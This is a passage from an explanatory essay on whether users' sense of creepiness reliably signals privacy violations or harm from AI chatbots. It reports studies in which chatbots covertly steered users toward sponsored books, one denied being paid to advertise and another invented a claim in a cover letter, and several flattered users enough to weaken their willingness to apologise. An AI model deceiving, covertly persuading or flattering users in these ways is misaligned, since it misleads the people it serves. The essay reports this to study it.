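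The test could not prove that no phone ever listens. A program that taps through an app may not trigger everything a person would, and the researchers could have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. In 2019 the security company Wandera tested people's suspicion more directly in a tiny experiment, playing pet-food ads to an iPhone and a Samsung phone for half an hour a day over three days. The phones later showed no pet-food ads, and they used about as much data as identical phones in a silent room.

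Later evidence is more mixed. In 2023 and 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group, an American media company, had advertised a service called "Active Listening", which it said could target ads using conversations picked up by smart devices. The company then said it did not listen to conversations and used only aggregated data from other firms. The sales pitch is weak evidence that the technology worked, but it is a good reason to investigate.

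Phones have also recorded people by accident. In a settlement made public in January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million over claims that its voice assistant Siri had switched on by mistake and recorded private conversations. Apple denied wrongdoing. Accidental recording would break most people's expectations even if it never led to an ad.

A suspicious ad may often have come from more ordinary tracking. The friend may have searched for the product, and an advertiser may have linked the two people through their location or a shared internet connection. Some of that tracking is hard to defend. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the data broker X-Mode Social from selling sensitive location data after accusing it of selling data that could reveal visits to medical clinics. If someone shares their location with a weather app to get a forecast, and the app's maker sells it to a broker,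 the sale breaks the terms on which they shared it.

Coincidence is also possible, because people see many ads and remember the ones that match a recent conversation. An investigator who finds that the microphone was off has ruled out one explanation but should still find out why the ad appeared, because closing the complaint then could leave a real violation in place.

### Target and the pregnant teenager

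People usually take the suspected mechanism for granted in the story about Target, an American retail chain, although the incident itself is poorly documented. Charles Duhigg told the story in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2012. An angry father went to a store near Minneapolis and asked why Target was sending his high-school daughter coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologized. When he called a few days later to apologize again, the father said his daughter was in fact pregnant.

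Duhigg attributed the story to an employee who had taken part in the conversation, and did not name the father, the daughter or the manager. Target told him almost all of his statements were inaccurate, but declined to say which ones. Critics have since pointed out that even if the exchange happened, it doesn't show that Target had predicted the pregnancy. Stores send baby coupons to many households, and some of those will include a pregnant teenager whose parents don't know.

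The evidence that Target tried to predict pregnancies is better. Andrew Pole, a statistician who worked there, described the project to Duhigg on the record. His team looked for changes in what women bought, such as more unscented lotion and certain supplements, and gave shoppers a pregnancy score. Duhigg did not report how often the scores were right. The 87% chance of pregnancy mentioned in his article was for a fictional shopper.

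If the coupons were part of a mass mailing, Target had inferred nothing about the daughter, and any suspicion that it had worked out her secret would be a false alarm. If they came from her score, she had bought ordinary products to use them, and Target used those purchases to infer that she was pregnant. It then mailed coupons based on that inference to a house where her father could see them. Both the inference and the mailing would break the terms on which she gave Target the information.

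The father would have reacted the same way in both cases. To tell them apart, Target would have had to check its records to see whether the daughter had a score and whether that score had affected her mailing. The same records would have shown whether Target had scored other customers who never suspected anything. According to Duhigg, Target later began placing baby coupons next to ads for things like lawn mowers, so that pregnant women would think the selection was random.

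## Serious harms that rarely feel creepy

Target made its predictions harder to notice by placing baby coupons next to ads for lawn mowers, but it was still making them. Anyone who judged the program by complaints about it would have thought it had improved. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks creepiness is a bad guide to privacy in general. He argues this in the book chapter *What Privacy Isn't* and in The Markup's interview *Why Privacy Matters* (2022).

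Richards first objects that people find harmless things creepy because they are new. His examples are eating raw fish for the first time and a news feed algorithm, either of which may turn out to be helpful or even great. His second and, he thinks, more important objection is that people don't find a practice creepy if they never see it, as with secret social scoring and racially biased algorithms. They learn only that they didn't get the mortgage or the college place. Third, he argues that the companies collecting the data can change what people find creepy, and he accuses Facebook of running a "long con" to make surveillance seem normal.

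Richards would rather ask who gains power over whom, because information about people gives others power over them. He says privacy isn't about contextual integrity either. But his first two objections don't count against that theory, because an investigator can compare a flow of information with the norms of its setting whether or not anyone feels uneasy. His third objection might, because a company that can change what people find creepy may also be able to change what they expect.

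The second objection is partly true by definition, since nobody can be creeped out by a practice they don't know about. It is less obvious whether people also miss problems they could notice, or even plainly visible ones.

### A score that patients never saw

One of the best-measured cases of hidden scoring comes from American health care, where hospitals use software to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as more attention from nurses. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of one widely used program, based on the records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score and automatically put those in the top 3% forward for extra help.

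At that cutoff, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the gap would raise Black patients' share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

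The study measured who missed out on extra help, not how much their health suffered as a result. Those patients probably couldn't have complained, because someone who doesn't get an offer has nothing to react to. Even someone who read the program's full list of inputs might have found nothing odd, since race was not among them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could compare thousands of scores with medical records.

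### Ads inside the answer

A hidden ad is easier to notice than a hidden score, because the user at least reads the ad's words. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how often people notice one. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

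Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Participants also chose twice whether to give up their book for $1, once before and once after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
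|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% | -1.2 points |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% | -3.2 points |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about -5 points |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | -5.0 points |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% | about -5 points |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot began trying to persuade people. It praised the sponsored books and either added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Playing down the other books predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored ones did. This may be one reason so few people noticed, since a lukewarm description of a rival book doesn't look like an ad.

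Only 22.3% of people whose chatbot argued openly for sponsored books said they had noticed any bias, and 14.6% said so when the chatbot hid its purpose. These figures probably overstate how many would have complained on their own, because they were answering a direct question.

Steering people toward sponsored books without telling them breaks a reasonable expectation, and most participants missed this norm violation. The evidence of harm is much weaker. The sponsored books were chosen at random, not for poor quality, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. Steering someone toward an expensive loan could do more damage, but Salvi and colleagues tested only books.

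Few participants changed their minds after learning about the sponsorship. Before the explanation, between 30% and 39% of each group had kept the book, so a drop of five points means roughly one in seven of those people gave it up. The researchers interpret the drop as a reaction against manipulation, but they did not ask people how they felt about it.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) studied 179 people who thought they were assessing a chatbot's personality. For about two-thirds of them, the chatbot worked brand names into its answers, and for half of that group, a "Sponsored" link also appeared under the reply. Most people who got ads noticed the brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. Roughly half of those shown the link said they hadn't seen it. People rated the stronger of the two models tested as more credible when it included ads without the link than when it had no ads. Some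 took the brand names for references.

People's reactions changed once they understood that the chatbot was advertising to them. Some felt "angered" and "tricked". One participant had asked the chatbot if someone was paying it to advertise, and complained that it had lied by saying no. Another opened the profile the system had built to target the ads, saw that it described their character traits, and found it "creepy" that the chatbot had stored so much.

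The profile felt creepy, while the ads mostly made people angry or annoyed. That fits the ambiguous-threat account, because once people learn that a chatbot was selling to them, its purpose is no longer ambiguous.

One ad could have done harm outside the chat. When a participant asked for help with a cover letter, the chatbot wrote that the applicant used Canva, a design website, to make classroom materials. The participant caught the invented claim, but an applicant in a hurry might have sent it to an employer.

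### Personalization that people noticed

Most of those participants didn't know the chatbot was advertising to them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied personalization that people could notice, and asked directly about creepiness. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking to a chatbot about their relationships, on topics including setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

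The team randomly divided participants into three groups. In the control group, the chatbot started fresh each day. In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand about health, politics, personality and recent life events.

Participants in both personalized groups rated the chatbot as more tailored to them than the control group did, by 0.67 standard deviations with memory and 0.79 with the survey. But neither kind of personalization significantly changed how creepy they found it. Compared with the control group, creepiness ratings were 0.11 standard deviations lower with memory (p = 0.150) and 0.04 lower with the survey (p = 0.636).

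Akbulut and colleagues write in a figure caption that memory reduced perceptions of creepiness, but their reported test doesn't support this. When they accounted for how often participants used AI elsewhere, the result came closer to significance but still fell short (p = 0.098). A safer conclusion is that neither kind of personalization made the chatbot much creepier, since the reported standard errors suggest that an increase of more than about an eighth of a standard deviation is unlikely in either group.

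Memory may have led people to share more with the chatbot without realizing it. A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in their messages. The count rose over the five days in every group, but about 60% faster with memory than in the control group (p = 0.011). Yet the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate or say they had disclosed more about themselves.

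This result needs confirming. The team had not planned to analyze the count in advance and did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Over all five days, the average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The count also treated a mild opinion and a painful secret as one disclosure each.

Disclosing more because of an AI's memory would not in itself be a harm. Someone planning a hard conversation with a partner may get better advice by explaining more. The personalized groups did not report significantly more regret about sharing information than the control group did. In a final task that measured gullibility, participants listed uses for a paperclip with the help of AI suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither personalized group accepted significantly more of the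 impossible suggestions than the control group did.

So the study doesn't show that people missed a harm. But the researchers told the personalized chatbots to work personal details in subtly, and not to say directly that they had a summary or survey. They also told the chatbots to use only what people had stated and not to speculate further, which discouraged the unexpected, intrusive inferences that Monteiro and colleagues found people were least comfortable with.

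If Alice's chatbot had followed the same instructions about subtlety, it would probably have recommended short walks without adding "given your health", and she would have had nothing to complain about. But the note about her health condition would still have been stored and could still have affected later answers, and her manager might still have been able to read the chats. A company can reduce complaints by changing how a chatbot words its replies, without changing what it stores or who can see it.

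### Flattery in plain sight

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than they deserve. It requires no stored information, and the user reads every word of it. Suppose Alice snaps at her manager and asks the chatbot if she was wrong. If it tells her her reaction was completely understandable, she may well be grateful.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

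In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot either to support what the person had done or to disapprove of it. People who got support rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who got disapproval. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior.

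Participants rated the supportive chatbot's answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". The team did not ask about creepiness, so some people may have felt uneasy and still given good ratings. But if the flattery had unsettled many of them, one would expect lower ratings.

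How much damage the flattery did is less certain. The other chatbot was far from neutral, since the researchers told it to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than flattery making them less willing. The researchers also chose conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault, so some participants may have had little to apologize for.

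The other two experiments avoid the second problem, because 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where the Reddit community had judged the writer to be wrong. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. But these conflicts were imaginary, and all three experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies measured different things, so this doesn't contradict the finding about apologies, but it is a reason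 to be cautious about the size of the effect.

The same team ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, in which those assigned a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were a little less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 and 5.70 out of 7), though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, but a gradual change like this would be hard for any one user to notice or to blame on a chatbot.

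In another of their experiments, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. A company that trained a chatbot on preferences like these could make the flattery worse while satisfaction scores improved.

In 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT but soon withdrew it because the chatbot had become too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company's own tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

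In this case, the testers' vague unease was a better warning than the user ratings. The testers were experts whose job was to look for problems, and they did not call the model creepy. Still, their reaction turned out to be right, and a company that dismissed every vague complaint would ignore a warning like theirs.

### When people can see what is happening

Someone who trusts the feeling of creepiness could reply to Richards that the problem in these examples is a lack of disclosure rather than the feeling itself, since people reacted once they knew what was going on. The participant who found the advertising profile creepy reacted as soon as they saw it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' comments about ChatGPT, describes people who lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realized its praise was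 flattery.

The reply works best for the hidden profile and the ads, where people didn't object because they were missing one fact. It works less well for flattery, because the user comments also include people who knew ChatGPT was flattering them and didn't mind. They were grateful for its validation and thought it had helped their mental health. Some of them may have been right, since encouragement can help someone who is struggling.

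*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three banners, each shown above a flattering chatbot for the whole conversation. One said only that the user was talking to an AI, another warned about sycophancy, and a third also warned about sycophancy's effects on relationships and well-being. The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot and made them less dependent on it, but did not meaningfully reduce their belief that they were right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

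Labels also did little against the bookselling chatbot. A warning and "Sponsored" tags lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the tag on a book but didn't realize that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion.

A more specific warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade them reduced its influence in conversations about policy. About 79% of the people who got this warning remembered it afterward. But people may be more guarded in a political argument than when choosing a novel or looking for comfort after a quarrel, so the warning might not help in those other situations.

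These results complicate the reply, because people may object to a practice once they can see it, but objecting doesn't necessarily protect them. For example, someone who trusts a chatbot less after reading a warning may still come away convinced that they don't owe anyone an apology.

Disclosure would have helped the hospital patients even less. A Black patient who learned her own risk score would have had no way to tell that a white patient with the same score was likely to be healthier. The unfairness appeared only in a comparison of many patients, so showing patients everything in their own records in the program would not have revealed it.

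## How much a report should change an estimate of risk

A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety when users have nothing to react to, as with the hospital program. When someone does complain, how much the company should raise its estimate of risk depends on how often people feel uneasy when something is wrong, how often they feel uneasy when nothing is, and how common problems are. Nobody appears to have measured all three for an AI system. The closest evidence comes from judgments of strangers' faces, because researchers can compare the reaction with what the stranger has done.

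### Judging strangers by their faces

Porter, England and colleagues (2008), in *Is the face a window to the soul?*, showed people photographs of 34 men, half of them recipients of the Nobel Peace Prize or the Order of Canada and half fugitives from the America's Most Wanted list. The team matched the two sets for facial hair, expression and ethnicity, and no participant recognized any of the men, according to Shaw (2019), in *What makes a person creepy?*.

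Participants first rated how trustworthy each man looked, without knowing that some were humanitarians and others were criminals. They judged 62.7% of the humanitarians correctly but only 48.8% of the criminals, which is about chance. When the researchers explained the two groups and asked participants to sort the faces, they did slightly better than chance on both. People who saw each face for 30 seconds were about as accurate and confident as people who saw it for a tenth of a second. Improbable Research's *Is the face a window to the soul?* (2017) quotes the team's conclusion that the face is "a rather opaque window to the soul".

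The chance that a distrusted face belongs to a criminal also depends heavily on the share of criminals in the set. If we count every wrong first judgment of a humanitarian as a false alarm, participants distrusted about 49% of the criminals and 37% of the humanitarians. Half of the men were criminals, so a distrusted face belonged to a criminal 57% of the time. If only 2% of the men had been criminals, that figure would have been less than 3%.

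Porter and colleagues asked about trustworthiness, but in 2017 Margo Watt, Rebecca Maitland and Catherine Gallagher asked about creepiness itself. According to the abstract in Improbable Research's *On Creepiness*, 48 students, 71% of them women, rated black-and-white photographs of white men's faces from 1 to 7 for creepiness, trustworthiness and attractiveness. Some were neutral faces from an image bank, some had seemed creepy to people in a pilot study, and some came from America's Most Wanted.

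*The Nature of Creepiness* (Matthews, 2019) describes a study in which students did not rate the wanted men as significantly creepier than the neutral faces. The students decided within seconds and were very confident. With only 48 raters, the study could have missed a small difference. According to Shaw, it also reused 15 photographs from the earlier study, so the two results are not fully independent.

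The students did respond to looks. They tended to trust attractive faces, and in some comparisons they found unattractive ones creepier. Another 185 undergraduates, asked to describe creepiness, associated it with the eyes and with thin, disheveled men aged 31 to 50. McAndrew and Koehnke's respondents had similarly picked out greasy hair and bulging eyes. Leger, Dong and colleagues found in *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism in ratings* that people also rate faces with more distinctive shapes as less trustworthy.

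Judging people more harshly for looking odd can have serious consequences. In a 2015 experiment that Shaw worked on, mock jurors needed less evidence to convict people who looked unattractive and untrustworthy. The jurors were also less likely to exonerate those people when later evidence proved their innocence.

Faces seem to carry a little information about trustworthiness. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy a face looks and how trustworthy its owner is. A separate analysis of individual judges' accuracy found a somewhat larger effect (0.27). People were better at judging aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than criminality or honesty. Foo and colleagues think this accuracy is too modest to be useful in practice.

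Some results give more support to first impressions. *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* describes research in which people picked out psychopathic traits from blended photographs of students and from five-second videos of prison inmates. But blending removes much of what makes each face different, so the blends may be easier to judge than a real person's face.

### How far this applies to software

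A photograph shows how someone looks but almost nothing about how they behave. Complaints about chatbots are usually about something the chatbot did, such as mentioning the user's health, so they could be much better evidence than a reaction to a face. They could also be worse, because people have had far less practice with chatbots than with each other.

A person's confidence is probably as poor a guide to risk with software as it is with faces. Alice may be certain that the company bought her medical records, but her certainty is little evidence that it did unless she can say what makes her think so. People may also judge software more harshly because it seems odd. They could complain about an unfamiliar voice but not about a familiar-looking app with worse data practices. Children, for example, wanted the cuddly robot Woobo despite its microphone.

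More time with the photographs didn't help people, presumably because there was little else in them to find. Similarly, another hour of chatting probably wouldn't tell Alice what the company has stored about her. The company can check its records, but it still has to decide when that is worth the trouble.

### Why a good alarm is often wrong

A useful alarm may give many false alarms. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why this is true of the body's defenses, such as coughing, vomiting and anxiety. These usually do little harm, while failing to respond to a real danger can be catastrophic.

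In Nesse's example, someone hears a noise that may be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of these escapes will be false alarms. That figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, since a roar is much more likely to be a lion than a rustle is. But even under the best possible rule, most escapes could still be false alarms.

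In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply the same reasoning to beliefs. They imagine an animal in a place with nine sticks for every snake. Moving away from a stick does the animal one unit of harm, and failing to move away from a snake does 50. The animal should treat an object as a snake even when what it sees is five times as likely to come from a stick. But if snakes are rare and hardly dangerous, it should move only on strong evidence.

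This reasoning doesn't show that creepiness is a good alarm, because a broken smoke detector that goes off at random also gives mostly false alarms. A useful alarm is more likely to go off when there is a fire than when there isn't. And if evolution did set the sensitivity of people's unease, it did so for the dangers their ancestors faced, so there is no reason to expect that sensitivity to be right for chatbots.

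Acting on an alarm also differs from believing it. A company can look into Alice's complaint while thinking that she is probably mistaken. McKay and Efferson similarly distinguish biases in behavior from biases in belief. People often investigate unclear threats too. McCall and colleagues cite a study in which participants read about threatening situations, such as waking up to a suspicious noise. The more ambiguous the situation was, the more often their first choice was to investigate.

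### When to investigate

The company can decide when to investigate by comparing the expected cost of investigating with that of doing nothing. Here p is the probability of a problem, C_false is the cost of investigating when there is no problem, and C_miss is the extra cost of ignoring a real problem.

If the company investigates, it wastes C_false whenever there was no problem, which has probability 1 − p. If it ignores the report, it pays C_miss whenever there was one, which has probability p. So investigating is cheaper on average when:

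(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), so the company should investigate when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, responding is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Nesse's version puts this threshold at 5% because it also includes the burden of responding when the danger is real.

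Other fields use the same kind of rule. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies it to software that sorts cases into categories. *The threshold model revisited* explains that doctors use a similar rule to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. They may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy (both examples are from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). Likewise, a company should need much less evidence to look at a log than to withdraw a product.

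C_false and C_miss are easy to get wrong. C_false includes staff time, but investigating may also mean reading Alice's private chats, which might bother her more than the remark did. C_miss should include only the damage that investigating could prevent. If an advertiser already has Alice's data and nobody can get it back, investigating can still protect other users, but it can do less for Alice.

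### An invented example

To use the rule, the company needs to know how likely it is that a reported chat broke a norm. In an invented example, suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 chats broke a norm. Users report 60 of those 200 as creepy, along with 294 of the other 9,800. Of the 354 reported chats, 60, or about 17%, broke a norm.

A user's report raises the chance that a chat broke a norm from 2% to 17%, because users report 30% of the chats that break a norm and only 3% of the others. Five out of six reports are therefore false alarms. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the company should still investigate every report, because investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 4.8%. In 10,000 chats, there would be 294 false alarms and 60 true reports. At $100 per false alarm, investigating them all would waste $29,400, whereas ignoring them all would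 cost $120,000.

The company would still miss 140 violations that nobody reported. Unreported chats are only slightly less likely than average to break a norm (1.5%, compared with 2% of all chats). Checking every unreported chat in full would cost more than it saved, but the company could check a random sample. Otherwise, it wouldn't know about the 140 violations.

The company can also sort the reports. Suppose 89 of them name a specific fact that the user didn't expect the chatbot to know, and 40 of those are true.

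| | Chats that break a norm | Other chats | Share that break a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report names a specific unexpected fact | 40 | 49 | 45% |
| Any other report | 20 | 245 | 8% |
| No report | 140 | 9,506 | 1.5% |
| All chats | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

Alice's complaint belongs in the first row because she can point to the words "given your health". A complaint that the chatbot was "just creepy" belongs in the second. The company should start with the specific reports but shouldn't discard the vague ones, because 8% is above the threshold. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 9%, and the company could reasonably ignore the vague reports. It would then miss 160 violations instead of 140.

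If 2,000 of the 10,000 chats had broken a norm and the reporting rates had stayed the same, 71% of the reports would have been true. So the same complaint is more likely to be true if it arrives just after an update known to have caused problems.

A real company could get very different numbers. No study appears to have tested whether specific reports are true more often than vague ones. That seems likely, since a report that states a specific fact is less likely to rest only on a vague dislike and gives the company something to check, but a company should test this on its own complaints.

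### The same reasoning for harm

Harm is usually rarer than norm violation. Most of the 200 chats that broke a norm would probably harm nobody, while a few chats that broke no norm might hurt someone, as with the home remedy that reacts badly with a medicine. If people reported harmful chats at the same rate as chats that break a norm, far fewer of the reports would involve harm than a broken norm.

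People may well report harmful replies as creepy less often than replies that break a norm. They complain about what surprises them, and a harmful reply can be unsurprising or even welcome, like the flattery that made people less willing to apologize. A report of creepiness should therefore usually raise the estimated chance of harm by less than it raises the estimated chance that a norm was broken.

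But a serious harm can also be much worse than a broken norm that hurts nobody, so it can be worth investigating even when it is less likely. The company might be right to check whether Alice's manager can read her chats even though it expects to find that he can't, but it would be wrong to tell its board that the complaint shows she has probably been harmed.

### What weakens a report

Many complaints are much stronger evidence than one, but only if people made them independently. Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that an update has broken a norm, and that any given user is ten times as likely to complain if it has. If the company asks a random user and that user complains, the chance rises to 17%. A second independent complaint from a random user raises it to 67%, and a third raises it to 95%.

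Now suppose the other two users hadn't noticed anything until they read the first user's post. They might have complained whether or not the update was at fault, so their complaints add almost nothing and the chance stays near 17%. Similarly, a thousand complaints copied from one viral post may provide little more evidence than the post itself.

A viral post can also prompt people to report something that really happened to them. To distinguish these reports from ones that only repeat the post, the company can check whether a complaint includes the user's own chat, whether that chat predates the post, and whether it contains details the post didn't mention. Kahn and Robison's test of My AI was better evidence than thousands of people sharing the original screenshots, because the test could have either supported or contradicted them.

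A report is also weaker evidence of risk if the user may just dislike what is new. Langer and König suggest that people in their night-time experiment found the questionnaire creepier partly because such requests are unusual at night, which made it harder to predict what would happen next. People differ in how much this bothers them. *Explorations in Creepiness* (2024), a survey of 278 people, reports that tolerance for ambiguity predicts how easily someone gets creeped out. It also identifies a susceptibility to feeling that things are "not just right".

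The company shouldn't discount someone's complaints just because they are easily unsettled. Their complaints are evidence of a problem if they complain more often when something is wrong. If a user calls every new feature creepy, another complaint from them is very little evidence of a problem with the latest one. Novelty is a less likely explanation when the user rarely complains and has used the product for a year without trouble.

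Finally, a report should change the estimate of risk much less once the company has found the cause. Alice's complaint made it slightly more likely that the company had bought her medical records. When the company traces "given your health" to her sick-leave email, which explains the remark, that likelihood should return to about what it was before she complained.

That doesn't settle whether the company broke a norm. The explanation also has to account for what happened, which Snap's statement about the My AI outage didn't do.

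### Unreliable feelings and reliable beliefs

Alice could also weigh her own reaction before she decides what to believe. In *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, Hutton (2025) argues that people can form reliable moral beliefs from unreliable emotions. He writes about emotions such as guilt and indignation, but his argument would also cover creepiness if it is a moral emotion, as Fischer and Fredericks think.

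Hutton accepts that moral emotions often misfire. People absorb prejudices from the society they grow up in, and a hangover or an annoying noise can make an innocent remark seem outrageous. Someone who believed whatever their emotions suggested would form many false beliefs, which seems to rule out emotions as a source of moral knowledge.

His answer is that people don't have to believe every emotion. He compares two women with the same eyesight. By day, 99% of what they seem to see is really there, but at night only 50% is. Amina always believes her eyes, so if she has as many visual experiences by night as by day, 74.5% of her beliefs are true. Saira withholds judgment at night, so she forms only half as many beliefs, but 99% of them are true.

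For emotions, Hutton suggests several signs that serve the same purpose as darkness. A person may feel embarrassed about their indignation or unsure that it is justified. They may be in a bad mood for no good reason, or notice that the emotion conflicts with something they already believe. Other people may react differently. These signs don't have to be very accurate, as long as each appears more often with emotions that misfire than with those that don't.

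He illustrates this with invented numbers. Amina, now a person with unreliable emotions, has 1,000 emotions, of which 800 are fitting. She feels bad about 160 of the 200 unfitting ones and 40 of the fitting ones. If she trusts only the remaining 800 emotions, 760 of her 800 beliefs are true, so her reliability rises from 80% to 95%. If she also forms no belief whenever she feels unsure, it rises to almost 99%.

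The argument shows that this is possible, but it depends on the signs appearing more often when an emotion is unfitting. The prejudice that causes an unfitting emotion may also stop the person from doubting it. Someone who grew up thinking that odd-looking people are dangerous probably won't feel embarrassed about finding one creepy. If Amina had felt bad about one in five of her emotions regardless of whether they were fitting, she would have discarded 160 fitting and 40 unfitting ones, and her reliability would have stayed at 80%.

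The face studies give some reason to doubt that confidence in an impression shows it is accurate. The students in Watt's study were highly confident in their creepiness ratings, which did not distinguish wanted criminals from neutral faces. *Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions* describes a slightly more encouraging 2009 study, in which people were most confident when judging extraversion, the only trait for which their judgments significantly matched the self-reports of the people they judged. But the paper notes that few researchers have looked at whether people know when their impressions are accurate.

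Advice from others has a similar problem when their judgments aren't independent. In Hutton's example, two people each have an independent 95% chance of noticing a sign that an emotion is misfiring, so at least one of them notices it 99.75% of the time. But if they share a prejudice, or have just read the same viral post, the second person may add nothing.

Hutton accepts part of this objection. He says his account won't work for people whose emotions are badly out of line with the moral truth, or who get too few signs that something is wrong. He also doesn't claim that everyone has the skill to notice those signs. So the disagreement is mostly about how many people, and which emotions, meet his conditions.

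Too few creepiness reports may be true at the outset to meet them. Suppose the users in the invented example had signs as good as Amina's first set, which caught 80% of the unfitting emotions and wrongly discarded 5% of the fitting ones. If they kept quiet whenever they noticed such a sign, about 57 true reports and 59 false ones would remain. The share of true reports would rise sharply from 17%, but only to about half. The signs also wouldn't reveal any of the 140 violations that nobody found creepy, because they only help people discard reactions they already have.

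The company can still ask Alice about the signs. She might say she was already in a bad mood, or that a friend with the same chatbot thought the remark was ordinary. Either answer would be reason to trust her reaction a little less. But the company's records are a better check, because Alice's mood could not have changed what the software saved from her email a week earlier.

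## Responding to a report, and what a fall in complaints shows

Suppose the company confirms that its software turned Alice's two-day fever into a note about a lasting health condition, and that the chatbot used the note to plan her trip. The company could stop the software from saving such notes, tell users about them, or give users a setting that controls them. It could also instruct the chatbot to recommend short walks without adding "given your health". Any of these changes might prevent another complaint like Alice's, but the last wouldn't make her safer, because the chatbot would still be using the note.

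### Changing the practice

If the software never saves the note, the note can't distort a later answer. Her manager might still be able to read the original email in the chat log, so the company would have to check separately who can read the log. Unease should also fall, at least among new users, because the chatbot has no note to bring up.

A company can change the practice by changing the default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that its chatbot Claude doesn't store sensitive topics, such as health or religion, unless the user turns on a setting. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. Some users will want the setting on, since a chatbot that remembers a gluten allergy can suggest better recipes. Someone still needs to check that the default works, because ChatGPT appears to have saved health details despite a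 similar promise from OpenAI.

The company could instead keep the notes and make them more accurate, which would reduce the risk of bad advice but might not reduce unease. In *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?*, Reitinger, Wen and colleagues studied people who spent a week with a browser extension that showed what ad trackers could learn about them. Participants found accurate displays creepier than inaccurate ones. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, by contrast, wrong inferences caused more discomfort. The reason may again be that a chatbot's inferences are more useful to people than an advertiser's.

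### Disclosing it

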